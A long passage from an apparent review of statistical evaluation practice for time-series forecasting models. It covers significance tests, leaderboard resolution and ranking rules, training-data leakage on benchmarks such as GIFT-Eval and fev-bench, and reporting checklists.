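A result can be stable across seeds and still depend on the choice of datasets. *TinyCast* (2026) introduces a small pretrained forecaster that detects the periods of a series before forecasting it. On GIFT-Eval, retraining the model without the detector raised its error relative to the seasonal naive forecast from 0.7743 to 0.7814. The increase is about eight times the range over three seeds, but it wasn't distinguishable from zero when the developers resampled the benchmark's 97 configurations.

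Another feature of the model lowered the error by 0.012, more than the detector did. It changed the forecasts in only two configurations, both from the same dataset, so a benchmark without that dataset would have shown no gain from the feature.

The width of the interval also depends on whether researchers resample configurations or whole datasets. GIFT-Eval's 97 configurations come from 28 datasets, and several configurations may be the same series at different horizons. *TinyCast* scores 0.014 worse than a slightly larger model, Reverso-Nano. Resampling configurations gives a 95% interval of 0.003 to 0.025 for this gap, while resampling datasets gives −0.002 to 0.028. Only the first interval excludes zero, but it is too narrow because it treats related configurations as independent.

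### The Friedman test

Researchers can use the Friedman test to check whether several models differ across a collection of datasets. The test uses the models' average ranks, which would all be close to (*k* + 1)/2 if *k* models were equally good. The test statistic measures how far the averages are from that value:

$$Q=\frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(R_j-\frac{k+1}{2}\right)^{2}$$

where *N* is the number of datasets and *R<sub>j</sub>* is the average rank of model *j*. *A review and comparison of strategies for multi-step ahead time series forecasting* (2011) gives an equivalent formula. It adds that *Q* approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with *k* − 1 degrees of freedom if there are more than ten datasets and more than five models.

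Brigato and colleagues demonstrated the test on their hybrid model iPatch in the 2025 version of their study. These are the average ranks of the six models on 14 datasets:

| iPatch | TimeXer | PatchTST | TimeMixer | DLinear | iTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3.07** | 3.43 | 3.50 | 3.57 | 3.71 | 3.71 |

iPatch has the best average rank and the second-lowest average MSE, which many papers would present as a success. But the expected rank of each model by chance is 3.5, and none is far from it. The squared distances add up to 0.286. Multiplying by 12 × 14 / (6 × 7) = 4 gives *Q* = 1.14, whereas equally good models would average about 5. A significant result at the 5% level would need a *Q* above 11.07. The p-value is 0.95, which means that equally good models would produce ranks at least this far apart 95% of the time.

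Islam and Mohammed use the Nemenyi critical difference to identify which models differ, since the Friedman test doesn't. It is the smallest gap in average rank at which two models differ significantly. For six models on 14 datasets, it is about 2.0 places, but iPatch leads the last-placed models by only 0.64.

The critical difference also depends on what researchers count as an independent result. In the marketplace study, it was 0.37 places when every combination of customer and forecast date counted separately, and 0.92 with one date per customer. The ranking hardly changed, but gaps between 0.37 and 0.92 places were no longer significant.

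*EpiCastBench* (2026), a benchmark for epidemic forecasting, follows the Friedman test with a similar procedure. TimesFM has the best average rank at long horizons and Chronos-2 at shorter ones, but the differences among the pretrained forecasters are not significant at any horizon.

### The sign test

The sign test compares two models by counting the datasets on which each has the lower error. If the models were equally good and the datasets independent, each model would win a given dataset with a probability of one half. iPatch beats iTransformer on 11 of 14 datasets. The probability of at least 11 wins by chance is

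$$\sum_{w=11}^{14}\binom{14}{w}\frac{1}{2^{14}}=\frac{364+91+14+1}{16{,}384}=0.029$$

This is the one-sided p-value. The two-sided value, which also counts equally lopsided results in iTransformer's favour, is 0.057. Brigato and colleagues report 0.05 and call the difference significant. Neither value rounds to 0.05, though truncating 0.057 to two decimals would give it. They describe a test for a difference in either direction, so the relevant value is the two-sided one, which is just above the 5% threshold.

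Brigato and colleagues also compared all 15 pairs of the six models. Even if all six were equally good, we would expect about 0.9 of the 15 pairs to split 11 to 3 or worse. A standard correction for 15 comparisons would require 13 wins out of 14. There is a case for a more lenient test, since iPatch modifies iTransformer and improving on it was a natural goal, but Brigato and colleagues introduced the result as part of a search through all the pairs. The p-value of 0.029 would have been fair if they had chosen the single comparison between iPatch and iTransformer, and its direction, in advance.

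The datasets aren't fully independent either. iPatch wins on all four ETT sets, which come from only two transformers. Counting them as one dataset leaves 8 wins out of 11, with a two-sided p-value of 0.23.

The sign test also ignores the size of each difference. iPatch's win on ETTh2, where its MSE is 0.3779 against iTransformer's 0.3784, counts as much as its loss on MotorImagery, where its error is 26% higher. Because of that loss, iTransformer has the lower average MSE over all 14 datasets, at 0.570 against iPatch's 0.604.

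Comparing every pair of the eight models in the 2026 journal version would take 28 tests, which makes correcting for multiple comparisons even more important.

### The resolution of a leaderboard

Significance tests apply to differences that researchers have already observed. Sikder and Pillutla instead calculate how small a difference a leaderboard could detect. They define the resolution for two entries as the smallest true difference that a test at the 5% level would detect with 80% power, meaning four times out of five:

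$$\text{resolution}=\left(t_{0.975,\nu}+t_{0.80,\nu}\right)\times \mathrm{SE}$$

SE is the standard error of the average difference between the two entries. Whole datasets are the independent units in this calculation, so eight configurations of one dataset don't count as eight separate pieces of evidence. The two *t* values are percentiles of Student's t distribution, whose degrees of freedom, *ν*, depend on the number of datasets and how evenly the configurations are spread among them.

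An observed difference is significant if it exceeds the first *t* value times the standard error. If the true difference were exactly that large, noise would push the observed difference below the threshold about half the time. A true difference equal to the sum of the two *t* values times the standard error would be detected about 80% of the time.

GIFT-Eval sorts its entries by average rank over the 97 configurations. For the entries in fourth and fifth place, the standard error is 2.24 places and *ν* is 17.1, so the resolution is (2.11 + 0.86) × 2.24, or about 6.7 places. The two entries are 0.91 places apart. Sikder and Pillutla define the resolution of the whole leaderboard as the median over the nine neighbouring pairs in its top ten. On September 7, 2026, this was 6.8 places, and the median gap was 0.91. The top ten spanned 11.0 places, less than twice the resolution.

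The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of datasets, so detecting small gaps takes many datasets. Detecting the median gap would require about 48 times as many, or 1,342 instead of 28. This estimate may be too low because it assumes that differences between models would vary as much on new datasets as on the existing ones, and they varied more on the unrelated datasets in fev-bench.

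A gap smaller than the resolution can still be statistically significant. The ninth and tenth entries were 1.33 places apart, less than the resolution of 1.74 for that pair, but their difference had a p-value of 0.036. After a correction for testing nine pairs, the p-value rose to 0.33, and no difference between neighbouring entries remained significant.

Sikder and Pillutla also checked their test on resampled GIFT-Eval results with no true difference between entries. It gave false alarms 5.2% of the time, close to the intended 5%. For geometric averages of scaled errors, the rate rose to about 16% because a single dataset often accounted for most of the variation. They therefore used a rank-based test on dataset averages for this measure, and again found no significant differences between neighbouring entries after correction.

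New entries don't improve the resolution. GIFT-Eval had grown from 128 displayed entries to 170 by November 13, when its resolution was 17.3 places and its median gap was 0.48.

### Why BOOM can separate its entries

Sikder and Pillutla made the same calculation for other leaderboards, including Chronos Benchmark II, a set of 27 tasks from the developers of the Chronos models. The leaderboards use different measures, so the table gives the ratio of the resolution to the median gap between neighbours. A ratio above 1 means the typical gap is too small to detect reliably.

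| Leaderboard | Independent sources | Resolution divided by median gap | Neighbouring pairs separated, before correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| fev-bench | 39 dataset families | 3.6 | 0 of 9 |
| GIFT-Eval | 28 datasets | 7.5 | 1 of 9 |
| TIME | 39 datasets | 11 | 0 of 9 |
| Chronos Benchmark II | 19 sources | 19 | 0 of 9 |
| BOOM, by series | 2,554 series | 0.63 | 9 of 9 |
| BOOM, by domain | 23 domains | 2.04 | 5 of 9 |

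The spacing between entries matters as well as the number of sources. TIME and fev-bench have 39 sources each, but TIME's entries are closer together relative to the noise. On fev-bench, neighbours in the top ten typically differ by 2.1 percentage points in win rate, which is below the resolution of 7.5 points.

BOOM can separate all nine neighbouring pairs only if each of its 2,554 series counts as independent. Its series all come from monitored software systems, and related systems may behave alike. Even weak dependence would matter with so many series. If the differences between two models had the same correlation *ρ* for every pair of series, *n* series would contain as much information as

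$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.01, the 2,554 series would be worth about 96. When Sikder and Pillutla grouped the series into 23 domains instead, the ratio rose to 2.04 and five pairs remained separable before correction. One of the domains holds 44% of the results.

*SETAR-Tree* (2022), which introduces a tree-based forecaster, ranks methods on each series separately instead of averaging by dataset first, because this gives the Friedman test much more information. This helps if the series are nearly independent, but otherwise it makes differences between methods look more certain than they are.

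The best choice of unit depends on the claim. Someone who wants to forecast more series from the same kinds of software systems could reasonably treat each series as a unit, after checking for shared events. For a claim about new kinds of systems, the units should be whole domains. Neither calculation shows which model would be best for rainfall or retail sales, because BOOM contains no such data.

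### What significance tests leave open

With few datasets, a test can easily miss a real advantage. Suppose a model beats its rival on 70% of all possible datasets. On 14 datasets, a two-sided sign test at the 5% level requires at least 12 wins, and the model has a 16% chance of getting them.

A non-significant result therefore doesn't show that two models are equally good. GIFT-Eval's top two entries are 4.25 places apart, with a 95% interval from −2.40 to 10.89, so the data are compatible with no difference and with a lead of ten places. Brigato and colleagues' Friedman test for iPatch provides no evidence of a best model across their 14 datasets, but they go too far when they write that it demonstrates that there is "no real champion". To support a claim of equality, researchers would have to decide how large a difference matters in practice and show that the whole interval lies within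 that margin.

Large samples have the opposite problem, because even trivial differences become statistically significant. A paper should therefore report the size of a difference alongside its p-value. The result can also depend on the error measure. In the marketplace study, LightGBM had a lower average scaled error than the company's method but was significantly worse on absolute errors in the Diebold–Mariano test.

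Sikder and Pillutla point out that the published averages are exact for the fixed test set, so the leaderboard shows which entry scored best on GIFT-Eval's 97 configurations. Their tests address whether the order would hold for another equally reasonable selection of datasets. That selection is partly hypothetical, since benchmark developers choose from available data rather than drawing datasets at random from all possible forecasting problems.

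The standard errors also don't account for any fault or setting that affects every dataset in the same direction. If a developer gave a model too short a history on every dataset, the model's errors could be too high on almost all of them. Adding more datasets would then only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

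## Public leaderboards for pretrained forecasters

A public leaderboard gives developers fewer choices about how to evaluate their models and report the results. Every complete entry on GIFT-Eval covers the same 97 configurations, and the official code scores them all the same way. Developers can't drop a horizon, leave out a strong competitor or divide the errors by an unusual standard deviation. The leaderboard also publishes each entry's score on every configuration, so outsiders can recompute the ranking. In *TW3Cast*, Thierry and Rochet (2026) recomputed it for 129 entries with a short script.

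Developers run their own models and submit the scores, and the score files don't show how much history a model received or how many samples it drew. Most neighbouring entries have scores too close for the datasets to show which model is better. The ranking also depends on how the leaderboard combines the scores. Nobody can be sure that a model wasn't trained on the test data.

### Turning scores into an order

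*GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) uses 23 datasets, or 28 if the six parts of the M4 competition count separately. The last 10% of each dataset is the test set. The leaderboard ranks all entries on each configuration and then sorts them by average rank. According to Sikder and Pillutla, these ranks have been based on MASE since August 2025 and were previously based on a measure of probabilistic forecasts.

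fev-bench sorts its entries by win rate. Shchur and colleagues prove that this is the average rank in another form:

$$W=1-\frac{\bar R-1}{M-1}$$

where *W* is a model's win rate, *R̄* is its average rank and *M* is the number of models. A model that comes first on every task has a win rate of 1, and one that always comes last has a win rate of 0. The skill score, which fev-bench also shows, can give a different order. For point forecasts, TabPFN-TS is sixth by win rate but fourth by skill score.

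The TIME leaderboard ranks models by the geometric mean of their errors relative to the seasonal naive forecast. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), who built TIME, normally average over tasks. The rankings changed when they instead averaged over individual variables that shared a property, such as a strong trend. They call the best level of aggregation an open question.

### How a new entry reverses two others

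As the iPatch example showed, a model's average rank depends on which other models are in the table. In this invented example, models A and B are already on a leaderboard when model C arrives. The numbers are errors relative to the seasonal naive forecast:

| Task | Model A | Model B | Model C (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.70** | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 2 | **0.60** | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 3 | **0.50** | 0.60 | 0.70 |
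| 4 | 0.84 | **0.80** | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.94 | **0.90** | 0.92 |
| Average rank before C | **1.4** | 1.6 | – |
| Average rank after C | 1.8 | **1.6** | 2.6 |
| Geometric mean | **0.698** | 0.753 | 0.824 |

C beats A on tasks 4 and 5 but never beats B. A's average rank therefore gets worse while B's stays the same, and B moves into first place although nobody has rerun either model. B also takes the lead on win rate, rising from 40% to 70% because it beats C on every task, while A stays at 60%. The geometric means of A and B don't change, because they don't use C's scores.

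The new order reflects a real difference, since B is more consistent than A against this set of models. But it is hard to see why A's position relative to B should depend on whether C's developers submitted their model.

Sikder and Pillutla replayed the histories of four leaderboards to see how often entries swap places when their files have not changed. At each update, they counted the swapped pairs among unchanged entries that were already in the top ten. They skipped updates that changed the evaluation set.

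| Leaderboard | Ranking rule | Updates | Updates with a reversal | Reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIFT-Eval | Average rank | 141 | 14 | 20 |
| fev-bench | Win rate | 30 | 2 | 2 |
| Chronos Benchmark II | Average rank | 11 | 3 | 8 |
| TIME | Average rank (secondary column) | 44 | 12 | 13 |
| Total | | 226 | 31 | 43 |

A geometric mean of scaled errors gave no reversals on any of the four leaderboards, as its definition guarantees. Visitors would not have seen all 43 reversals in the main rankings, because TIME's 13 occurred in a column that doesn't determine the displayed order, and four of GIFT-Eval's 20 date from before it began ranking by MASE.

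The clearest case of new entries reordering existing ones came in the week to September 7, 2026, when three unrelated organisations each submitted an entry to GIFT-Eval. Without these entries, the average ranks of limix_moe, CastStar and Falcon-Agent would have been 20.59, 20.76 and 20.85. With them, the ranks were 22.24, 22.23 and 22.15, which reversed the order. The differences among the three models were far too small for the leaderboard to resolve, so neither order had much support.

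A developer can cause such changes unintentionally. When five sizes of Toto-2.0 joined GIFT-Eval in April 2026, two pairs of other models in the top ten swapped places. Sikder and Pillutla also tested what would happen if someone submitted a near-copy of an existing entry, and the top ten changed order in 42 of 128 cases. Between September 7 and November 13, 2026, GIFT-Eval had another eight reversals between unchanged entries, seven of them between limix_moe and EXAONE-Forecast-Agent.

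### What a geometric mean costs

Ranking models on each dataset limits the influence of any one dataset, because a model can't do worse than last place, but a geometric mean of errors has no such limit. If a model's error were 5% lower than its rival's on 89 of GIFT-Eval's 97 configurations but twice as high on the other eight, its geometric mean would be about 1% higher, and it would lose to the rival overall.

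Sikder and Pillutla compared all 45 pairs in the top ten on GIFT-Eval and calculated how much of the variance in each difference came from a single dataset. With geometric means, one dataset supplied more than half of the variance in 28 pairs, most often Solar, which has eight configurations on GIFT-Eval. The median share was 61% and the largest was 93%. With average ranks, the median share was 31%, and the share exceeded half in only three pairs.

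The two rules can disagree widely. One GIFT-Eval entry was 43rd by average rank and 7th by geometric mean. Sikder and Pillutla recommend a rule that doesn't depend on other entries, and they want leaderboards that adopt one to publish beside each comparison the largest share of variance from a single source. fev-bench also helps by showing both kinds of measure, so readers can see when a model's position depends on the rule. Its skill score caps each relative error at 100, which prevents a complete failure from dominating the score but would not reduce an error twice as high as a rival's.

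### Agentic systems at the top of GIFT-Eval

On September 7, 2026, the top ten entries on GIFT-Eval were all labeled agentic, meaning that they work in several steps and use agents or language models to help produce forecasts or choose among them. All ten select from or combine several forecasters for each series. The top entry combined two published methods, STRIDE and Synapse. STRIDE passes information from a small language model into a pretrained forecaster, and Synapse adjusts the weights of several forecasters at prediction time. Thierry and Rochet found no public description of the second entry, EXAONE-Forecast-Agent.

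Nine of the ten declared no reproduction code, compared with 55 of all 130 registered entries. The test data are public, so a system that picks a forecaster for each configuration could pick the one with the lowest test error, and outsiders can't rule this out from a file of scores. Nothing suggests that any of these entries did so. Missing code isn't evidence of a mistake, and a company may have commercial reasons to withhold it.

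TW3Cast shows that a system of this general kind can be open. It uses a fixed table that assigns each configuration a single model, a blend of models or a selection procedure, with no agent or language model. Thierry and Rochet chose the assignments using the last part of the training data, and they released the table, the scores and the code for running the system. TW3Cast ranked third on September 14 with an average rank of 19.4, between entries at 19.2 and 19.7. The best of its six base models, a fine-tuned version of Toto 2.0, ranked 23rd on its own.

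Thierry and Rochet also calculated the error that would result from choosing among the six base models by test error. TW3Cast's error was more than 10% higher than this on 30 of the 97 configurations, even though its fine-tuned models gave it an advantage on others. Selecting models on the test data could therefore lower error a great deal.

TW3Cast's fine-tuned models were trained on earlier parts of the series they forecast. This is legitimate on GIFT-Eval, which provides a training split for each dataset, and TW3Cast declares no test leakage. On fev-bench, however, submitters must report any training of a pretrained model on a task's dataset, including its training split. A high rank on GIFT-Eval therefore doesn't necessarily show that a model can forecast series it wasn't trained on.

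The leaderboard also doesn't settle whether to use an agentic system or a single pretrained model. By average rank, the group of entries statistically indistinguishable from the leader has only three members, all of them agentic. By geometric mean, the group has 16 or 17 members, depending on the test, and includes TimesFM-3, a pretrained model with public weights. In November 2026, another new pretrained model, Timestral-209M, ranked 11th on GIFT-Eval, third on TIME and fourth on fev-bench.

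### One model's training set is another's test set

Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Requirements for Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models*, traced the datasets used for 22 pretrained forecasters. They found no sign that any developers had tested a model on its own training data. But the developers had divided the public datasets differently, so one model's training set was often another's test set. All but 6% of the datasets had been used to pretrain or fine-tune at least one of the models. A table that compares the models may therefore favour those trained on the test data, even if each paper's own evaluation is sound.

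Dataset names don't reliably show which datasets overlap. Elecdemand, in the large public Monash archive, is part of the Australian Electricity Demand dataset with every value divided by 1,000. The usual Electricity dataset appears elsewhere as ECL. Datasets that seem to match can also be different. For example, two collections contain ride-share data from the same year, source and sampling frequency, but one covers Uber and the other Lyft.

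Solar is harder to trace. The training data for Chronos include solar power from every US state at five-minute and hourly intervals. GIFT-Eval uses only Alabama data, taken from a different repository, at four intervals from ten minutes to a week. TiRex and Toto were trained without Solar as a precaution, and the TiRex paper notes how hard it was to check whether the data were the same. Under fev-bench's rules, developers who trained a model on the five-minute readings would not have to report an overlap with a ten-minute version. Since Solar often dominates comparisons by geometric mean, an unnoticed overlap there could affect the results more than one elsewhere.

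A model can also forecast more accurately when it trains on related series that cover the test period. Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz on transport in Madrid. When all the training data ended before the test period, a model forecast metro use with a mean absolute error of 439. When the bus, road and train data continued through the test period, the error fell 43% to 248, even though the metro data still ended before it.

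Those series were closely related, so Meyer and colleagues tried a more varied training set. They trained a small network to forecast the S&P 500 during the 2020 stock market crash. In one version, the training data included other countries' share indices for 2020, which made up less than 1% of all observations. Up to May 1, that version's average error was 190, compared with 217 for the version without the 2020 data, and it did better with eight of ten random seeds. After that date, the two versions barely differed. The test covered only one target and one unusually large shock, and nobody has measured the effect in the large pretrained models on the leaderboards.

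### Declaring, replacing and detecting leaks

Aksu and colleagues supplied a pretraining collection that doesn't overlap with GIFT-Eval's test data, but developers may use other data, and they declare any leakage themselves. In September 2026, developers had declared leakage for 17 entries, none of which was in the top ten. Other researchers use these declarations to decide which models to compare. For example, *Don't Learn the Shape* (2026) leaves Lag-Llama and the first TimesFM out of its main table because of declared leakage.

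fev-bench asks for a declaration on every task and replaces each affected score with that of Chronos-Bolt, an older pretrained model. (Chronos-Bolt has no declared overlap with fev-bench, although it does declare leakage on GIFT-Eval.) Replacement can change a ranking. Suppose a model's relative errors are 0.40 on one task and 0.80 on three others. Its geometric mean is 0.67, ahead of a rival that scores 0.70 on all four. If the first task has leaked and Chronos-Bolt scored 0.75 on it, the model's mean rises to 0.79 and the rival takes the lead. This is the right result if the model had memorised the data. But if it would have scored 0.45 without having seen them, its mean would have been 0.69 and it should have stayed ahead.

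In fev-bench's own results, replacement made little difference. Shchur and colleagues dropped the ten tasks that had leaked to at least one model and found the same order, although TimesFM-2.5's gap behind TiRex narrowed from 3.4 to 2.0 points of win rate. They left Moirai-2.0 out of this check because it has too many affected tasks. Chronos-Bolt supplies 28 of Moirai-2.0's 100 scores, which probably helps explain why the two models have almost the same win rate, 67.4% and 67.0%. On Chronos Benchmark II, Sikder and Pillutla replaced 74 flagged results in the same way, and the number of reversed pairs fell from eight to four.

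Both leaderboards rely on developers to report honestly whether their training data overlaps with the benchmark. On fev-bench, a developer can avoid losing a score by not declaring an overlap. Shchur and colleagues argue that self-reporting is the only practical option for a public benchmark, because detecting leakage automatically is still an unsolved problem.

Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) made a first attempt at detection in *TSFMAudit*, assuming that a model adapts unusually easily to data it was already trained on. They briefly fine-tuned each model on a dataset and measured how fast its error fell and how far its weights moved. Because some datasets are easy for any model, they compared these measurements with those of four reference forecasters not pretrained on time series. A simple classifier turned the comparison into a risk score. They set its threshold so that it flagged no clean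 dataset in a validation set.

On six pretrained forecasters and 137 datasets, the best version of the method had a balanced accuracy of 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Its correlation with the labels was 0.125, where 1 is perfect. It did better than ten methods adapted from language model research, but it is much too weak to use for policing a leaderboard. The labels were also imperfect, because they came from developers' own documentation and an undisclosed overlap would be labelled clean.

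Li and colleagues then applied the audit to 50 datasets from TIME that they had assumed were clean, and cleared 97.3% of the 300 combinations of model and dataset. They present this as support for TIME's claim to be free of leakage, but given their assumption, it mainly shows that the audit rarely flags clean datasets. An audit designed to avoid flagging datasets would probably clear many leaked ones too.

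### New datasets

Qiao and colleagues tried to avoid leakage by collecting 50 datasets that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used. The data come from government portals, industrial and academic partners, open repositories and forecasting competitions. Automated checks flagged series that were nearly constant, had too many gaps or looked like pure noise. People then decided what to keep, with help from a language model, and chose horizons to suit each application.

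New datasets make it much less likely that the standard training collections contain the test data. Results on TIME suggest that leakage doesn't explain all the recent progress on older benchmarks, since Chronos-2 beat Chronos-Bolt, Moirai 2.0 beat the original Moirai, and TimesFM 2.5 beat both of its predecessors.

However, some of the sources were already public, so an earlier model could have trained on the same data under another name. Shchur and colleagues point out that nothing stops future models from training on TIME, so TIME will also come to depend on self-reporting. Even with new datasets, information can leak indirectly if a model has trained on related series from the same months. Meyer and colleagues therefore propose letting developers train on any data and testing all models only on data from after the latest date in any model's training set.

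### Forecasts made before the outcome exists

*TS-Arena* (2025) describes a platform, built by some of the same researchers, that meets this requirement. At a scheduled time, the platform gives participants the latest 1,000 values of each series. They must submit their forecasts before the next value arrives, so they have at most 15 minutes for quarter-hourly data and an hour for hourly data. The platform scores the forecasts once the full horizon of one or three days has passed. No model can have trained on values that don't exist yet, so this rules out both direct and indirect leakage.

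The platform doesn't remove other sources of error. It began with 186 series, all from electricity markets and grids, so a model that does well there may not forecast retail sales well. It scores only point forecasts. It also leaves out generation from coal and gas because those series depend heavily on weather and demand, and the platform doesn't supply data on either.

The researchers also produced the first published results retrospectively, running each model on 2025 data from after its release. This should prevent leakage if the released weights hadn't changed, but it lacks the guarantee of a forecast submitted in advance. The platform rates models with Elo, a system from chess in which a model gains points by beating others. Chronos-2 came first with 1,289, followed by TiRex with 1,270 and Moirai 2.0 with 1,263, and their intervals overlap heavily. Amazon develops Chronos-2 and also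 runs fev-bench, where the model leads. Chronos-2's strong results on TIME and TS-Arena make it less likely that this lead comes from Amazon's choice of tasks.

TiRex had a lower average MASE than Chronos-2, 0.682 compared with 0.732, but the averages cover different periods because TiRex had competed since May and Chronos-2 only since its release in October. The Elo intervals are also hard to interpret because they come from replaying the same rounds in random order, so they don't show how much a rating would change with different rounds. *TS-Arena* describes the intervals as narrower for models with more rounds, but the interval is 182 points wide for the largest Chronos-Bolt, which had 5,090 rounds, and 183 points wide for Chronos-2, which had 1,488.

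Shchur and colleagues consider this kind of test unsuitable for developing models because it takes months to get results. TS-Arena's rounds take only a few days, but a reliable ranking needs many of them, and a developer may want to compare dozens of versions in a week. The platform therefore also publishes an archive of past rounds every quarter for faster testing. Later models can train on a published archive, so it protects against leakage only for models released before the rounds took place.

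## Reporting standards and what they would fix

Nobody can impose one procedure on all the tables in papers, as a leaderboard's developers can on its entries. Several groups of researchers have therefore written lists of what authors should report, and others have built shared test software that makes some decisions for them. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) wrote in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* that forecasting had no generally accepted standard for evaluation. The proposals since then overlap only partly, and none covers every step from choosing baselines to marking results in bold.

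### What the checklists cover

Moretti and colleagues propose a model card, a one-page form that accompanies a forecasting model. They filled one in for PatchTST on Electricity:

| Part of the card | What authors state | Entry for PatchTST |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Input window; whether the model can forecast series it wasn't trained on; treatment of missing values | 336 steps; yes; none needed |
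| Configuration | Whether the series share all parameters, some or none, and which | All shared |
| Preprocessing and extra inputs | Scaling in training and in use; calendar features, lagged values and other inputs | Standardisation of each series, plus RevIN; no extra inputs |
| Processing over time | Components; how time and memory grow with the length of the series | Convolution, then Transformer layers over patches; costs grow with the square of the number of patches |
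| Processing across series | Components; any graph of related series; how costs grow with the number of series | Not applicable |

The configuration entry would have shown TimeMixer's series-specific parameters, and whether TimeMixer beats iTransformer can depend on them. However, a card describes a model rather than the particular runs reported in a benchmark table. Moretti and colleagues themselves ran PatchTST on Electricity with and without calendar features, and the MSEs at a horizon of 96 were 0.128 and 0.134, respectively. The card's "no extra inputs" applies only to the second result, so a paper reporting both would need two cards.

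Sikder and Pillutla wrote a shorter list for pretrained forecasters. Each leaderboard entry would state five things:

- the length of history the model received;
- the rule that turns the separate scores into the displayed number;
- the number of test windows and the distance between them;
- any scaling of the inputs;
- the number of samples drawn from the model and the summary scored, such as their median.

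They note that the evaluation software sets three of the five, so a leaderboard could collect those automatically. Their list of settings that differ between two honest evaluations of the same model omits at least one, the use of extra inputs. When Moretti and colleagues gave the pretrained model Chronos-2 extra inputs on ETTm1, its MSE rose from 0.919 to 5.667 with 96 past steps and fell from 0.342 to 0.314 with 720. A leaderboard that allows extra inputs should record them too.

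Ait Yahia and colleagues propose a six-item protocol, with each item addressing a discrepancy they found in their audit. Authors would count parameters from the released code, test each model at both a common input length and its best one, and keep the last test batch. They would also report computing costs, include the seasonal naive forecast, and say whether a model's inputs include the position in the daily or weekly cycle.

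The amount of computation each model needs belongs on the list because parameter count is a poor guide to it. In one published comparison, TimeMixer and iTransformer have about 5.5 million parameters each, but TimeMixer needs 17 times as many arithmetic operations. The seasonal naive forecast belongs there too, because such a simple forecast can beat a trained model. On Exchange, which has no season, the equivalent is to repeat the last value. This has an MSE of 0.081 at a horizon of 96, against 0.084 for a fitted linear model, and 0.810 against 0.916 at a horizon of 720. The protocol should also tell authors to choose the best input length on validation data, which it currently doesn't.

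Epidemic forecasters have a broader standard called EPIFORGE, a 19-item checklist presented in *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research* (Pollett, Johansson and colleagues, 2021). A committee of six drafted it, and a panel of 46 modellers and users of forecasts rated each item's importance from 1 to 10. Items that averaged at least 8 were kept, and those below 5 were dropped. Authors who follow it state whether they made their forecasts before or after the events, how many models they considered at each stage of validation, and whether they were blind to the external validation data. They also justify their choice of horizon, error measure and comparison model.

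The table shows which faults each list would expose:

| Fault | Model card | Leaderboard fields | Six-item protocol | EPIFORGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing baselines | No | No | Seasonal naive only | Yes |
| Unequal tuning | No | No | No | Partly |
| Different input lengths | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not by name |
| Different scaling or extra inputs | Yes | Scaling only | Position in the cycle only | Yes |
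| Discarded test windows | No | Yes | Yes | Not by name |
| Misleading averages | No | Yes | No | Not by name |
| Selective bolding | No | No | No | No |
| Copied baseline results | No | No | No | No |

The three machine-learning lists all omit the tuning budget, although it can matter more than many of the details they include. EPIFORGE comes closest by including the number of models considered.

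### Mistakes that authors don't recognise

Disclosure doesn't help authors who don't recognize their mistakes. The guide by Hewamalage and colleagues is for these authors, especially data scientists who learned machine learning but not forecasting. It explains common errors rather than listing items to report.

One of its examples concerns papers that compare models by MAE but train only the new model to minimise absolute errors, while the others minimise squared errors. Suppose the next value has a two-thirds chance of being 0 and a one-third chance of being 10. The mean, 3.33, minimises expected squared error and has an MAE of 4.44. The median, 0, minimises expected absolute error and has an MAE of 3.33, which is 25% lower although neither forecast uses better information. The mean has the lower MSE, at 22.2 compared with 33.3 for the median. EPIFORGE covers the method of fitting, but none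 of the machine-learning lists includes the training loss.

Leakage can be just as hard to notice. If researchers smooth or decompose a whole series before splitting it, information from the test period enters the training data. A forecast's horizon can also be shorter in practice than stated. A one-day-ahead forecast that uses averages over the whole current day can't run until midnight, so users who work from 9 to 5 receive it on the day it was supposed to predict. An author could fill in the model card carefully and still make both mistakes.

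### Who makes authors comply

The model card and the six-item protocol are recommendations without enforcement. The NeurIPS checklist has the backing of a conference, but it covers machine-learning papers of every kind, not forecasting in particular. Pollett and colleagues only encourage journals to adopt EPIFORGE, though they point out that many medical journals require checklists for clinical trials and similar studies, and that reporting there has improved.

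Funders may have more influence than reviewers. *Can we create a `race to the top' for weather forecasts* (2026) sets out criteria for judging forecasts meant for small farmers. Developers would compare their forecasts with leading open-source models and with simple baselines, such as the usual weather for the time of year, and disclose any model selection or fine-tuning on the test data. The paper illustrates the risk of leaving this out with a group that trains a model on 2000–2020 and reports good forecasts of extreme rain for 2021–2025, which it calls a held-out test set. A funder pays to distribute the forecasts, but they perform much worse in use.

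Forecasting competitions very effectively prevent entrants from tuning on the test data, because the organisers don't disclose the test values. But Hewamalage and colleagues note that the series in the M3 and M4 competitions cover different dates, so one series' training data can reveal a shock, such as a recession, in another's test period. Competitions also usually test each series from a single starting date, so the results may depend on what happened next, such as Christmas sales.

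There seems to be little evidence on how closely forecasting researchers follow any of these lists. The nearest figures show what researchers do voluntarily. None of 50 language-processing papers reported every item that Dodge, Card and colleagues recommended, and about one in five forecasting preprints links to code.

Outsiders can measure compliance after publication. *A systematic review of the data, methods and environmental covariates*, which covers maps of the risk from mosquito-borne viruses, turned EPIFORGE into a score. It rated papers from 0 to 2 on each of nine criteria and called a total above 15 "very high". A paper that scored zero on one criterion and full marks on the rest would still earn the top rating, with 16 points. Separate results for each item would be more useful than a total for a benchmark table, because one fault can reverse the ranking.

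### Building the rules into software

With shared software, authors don't have to remember a rule or report that they followed it. Users of TFB, the benchmark suite by Qiu and colleagues, supply a model and a configuration file. The software then splits and scales the data, runs the tests, computes the errors and logs the settings.

For their own experiments, Qiu and colleagues trained the networks on squared errors, tried at most eight sets of hyperparameters for each method, and kept the last test batch. On the longer datasets they tried input windows of 96, 336 and 512 steps. Using the same training loss and keeping the last batch prevent two of the faults above, the unequal training losses and the discarded windows. TFB also includes statistical methods such as ARIMA. Qiu and colleagues found no statistical methods in TSLib (the Time-Series-Library) or BasicTS+.

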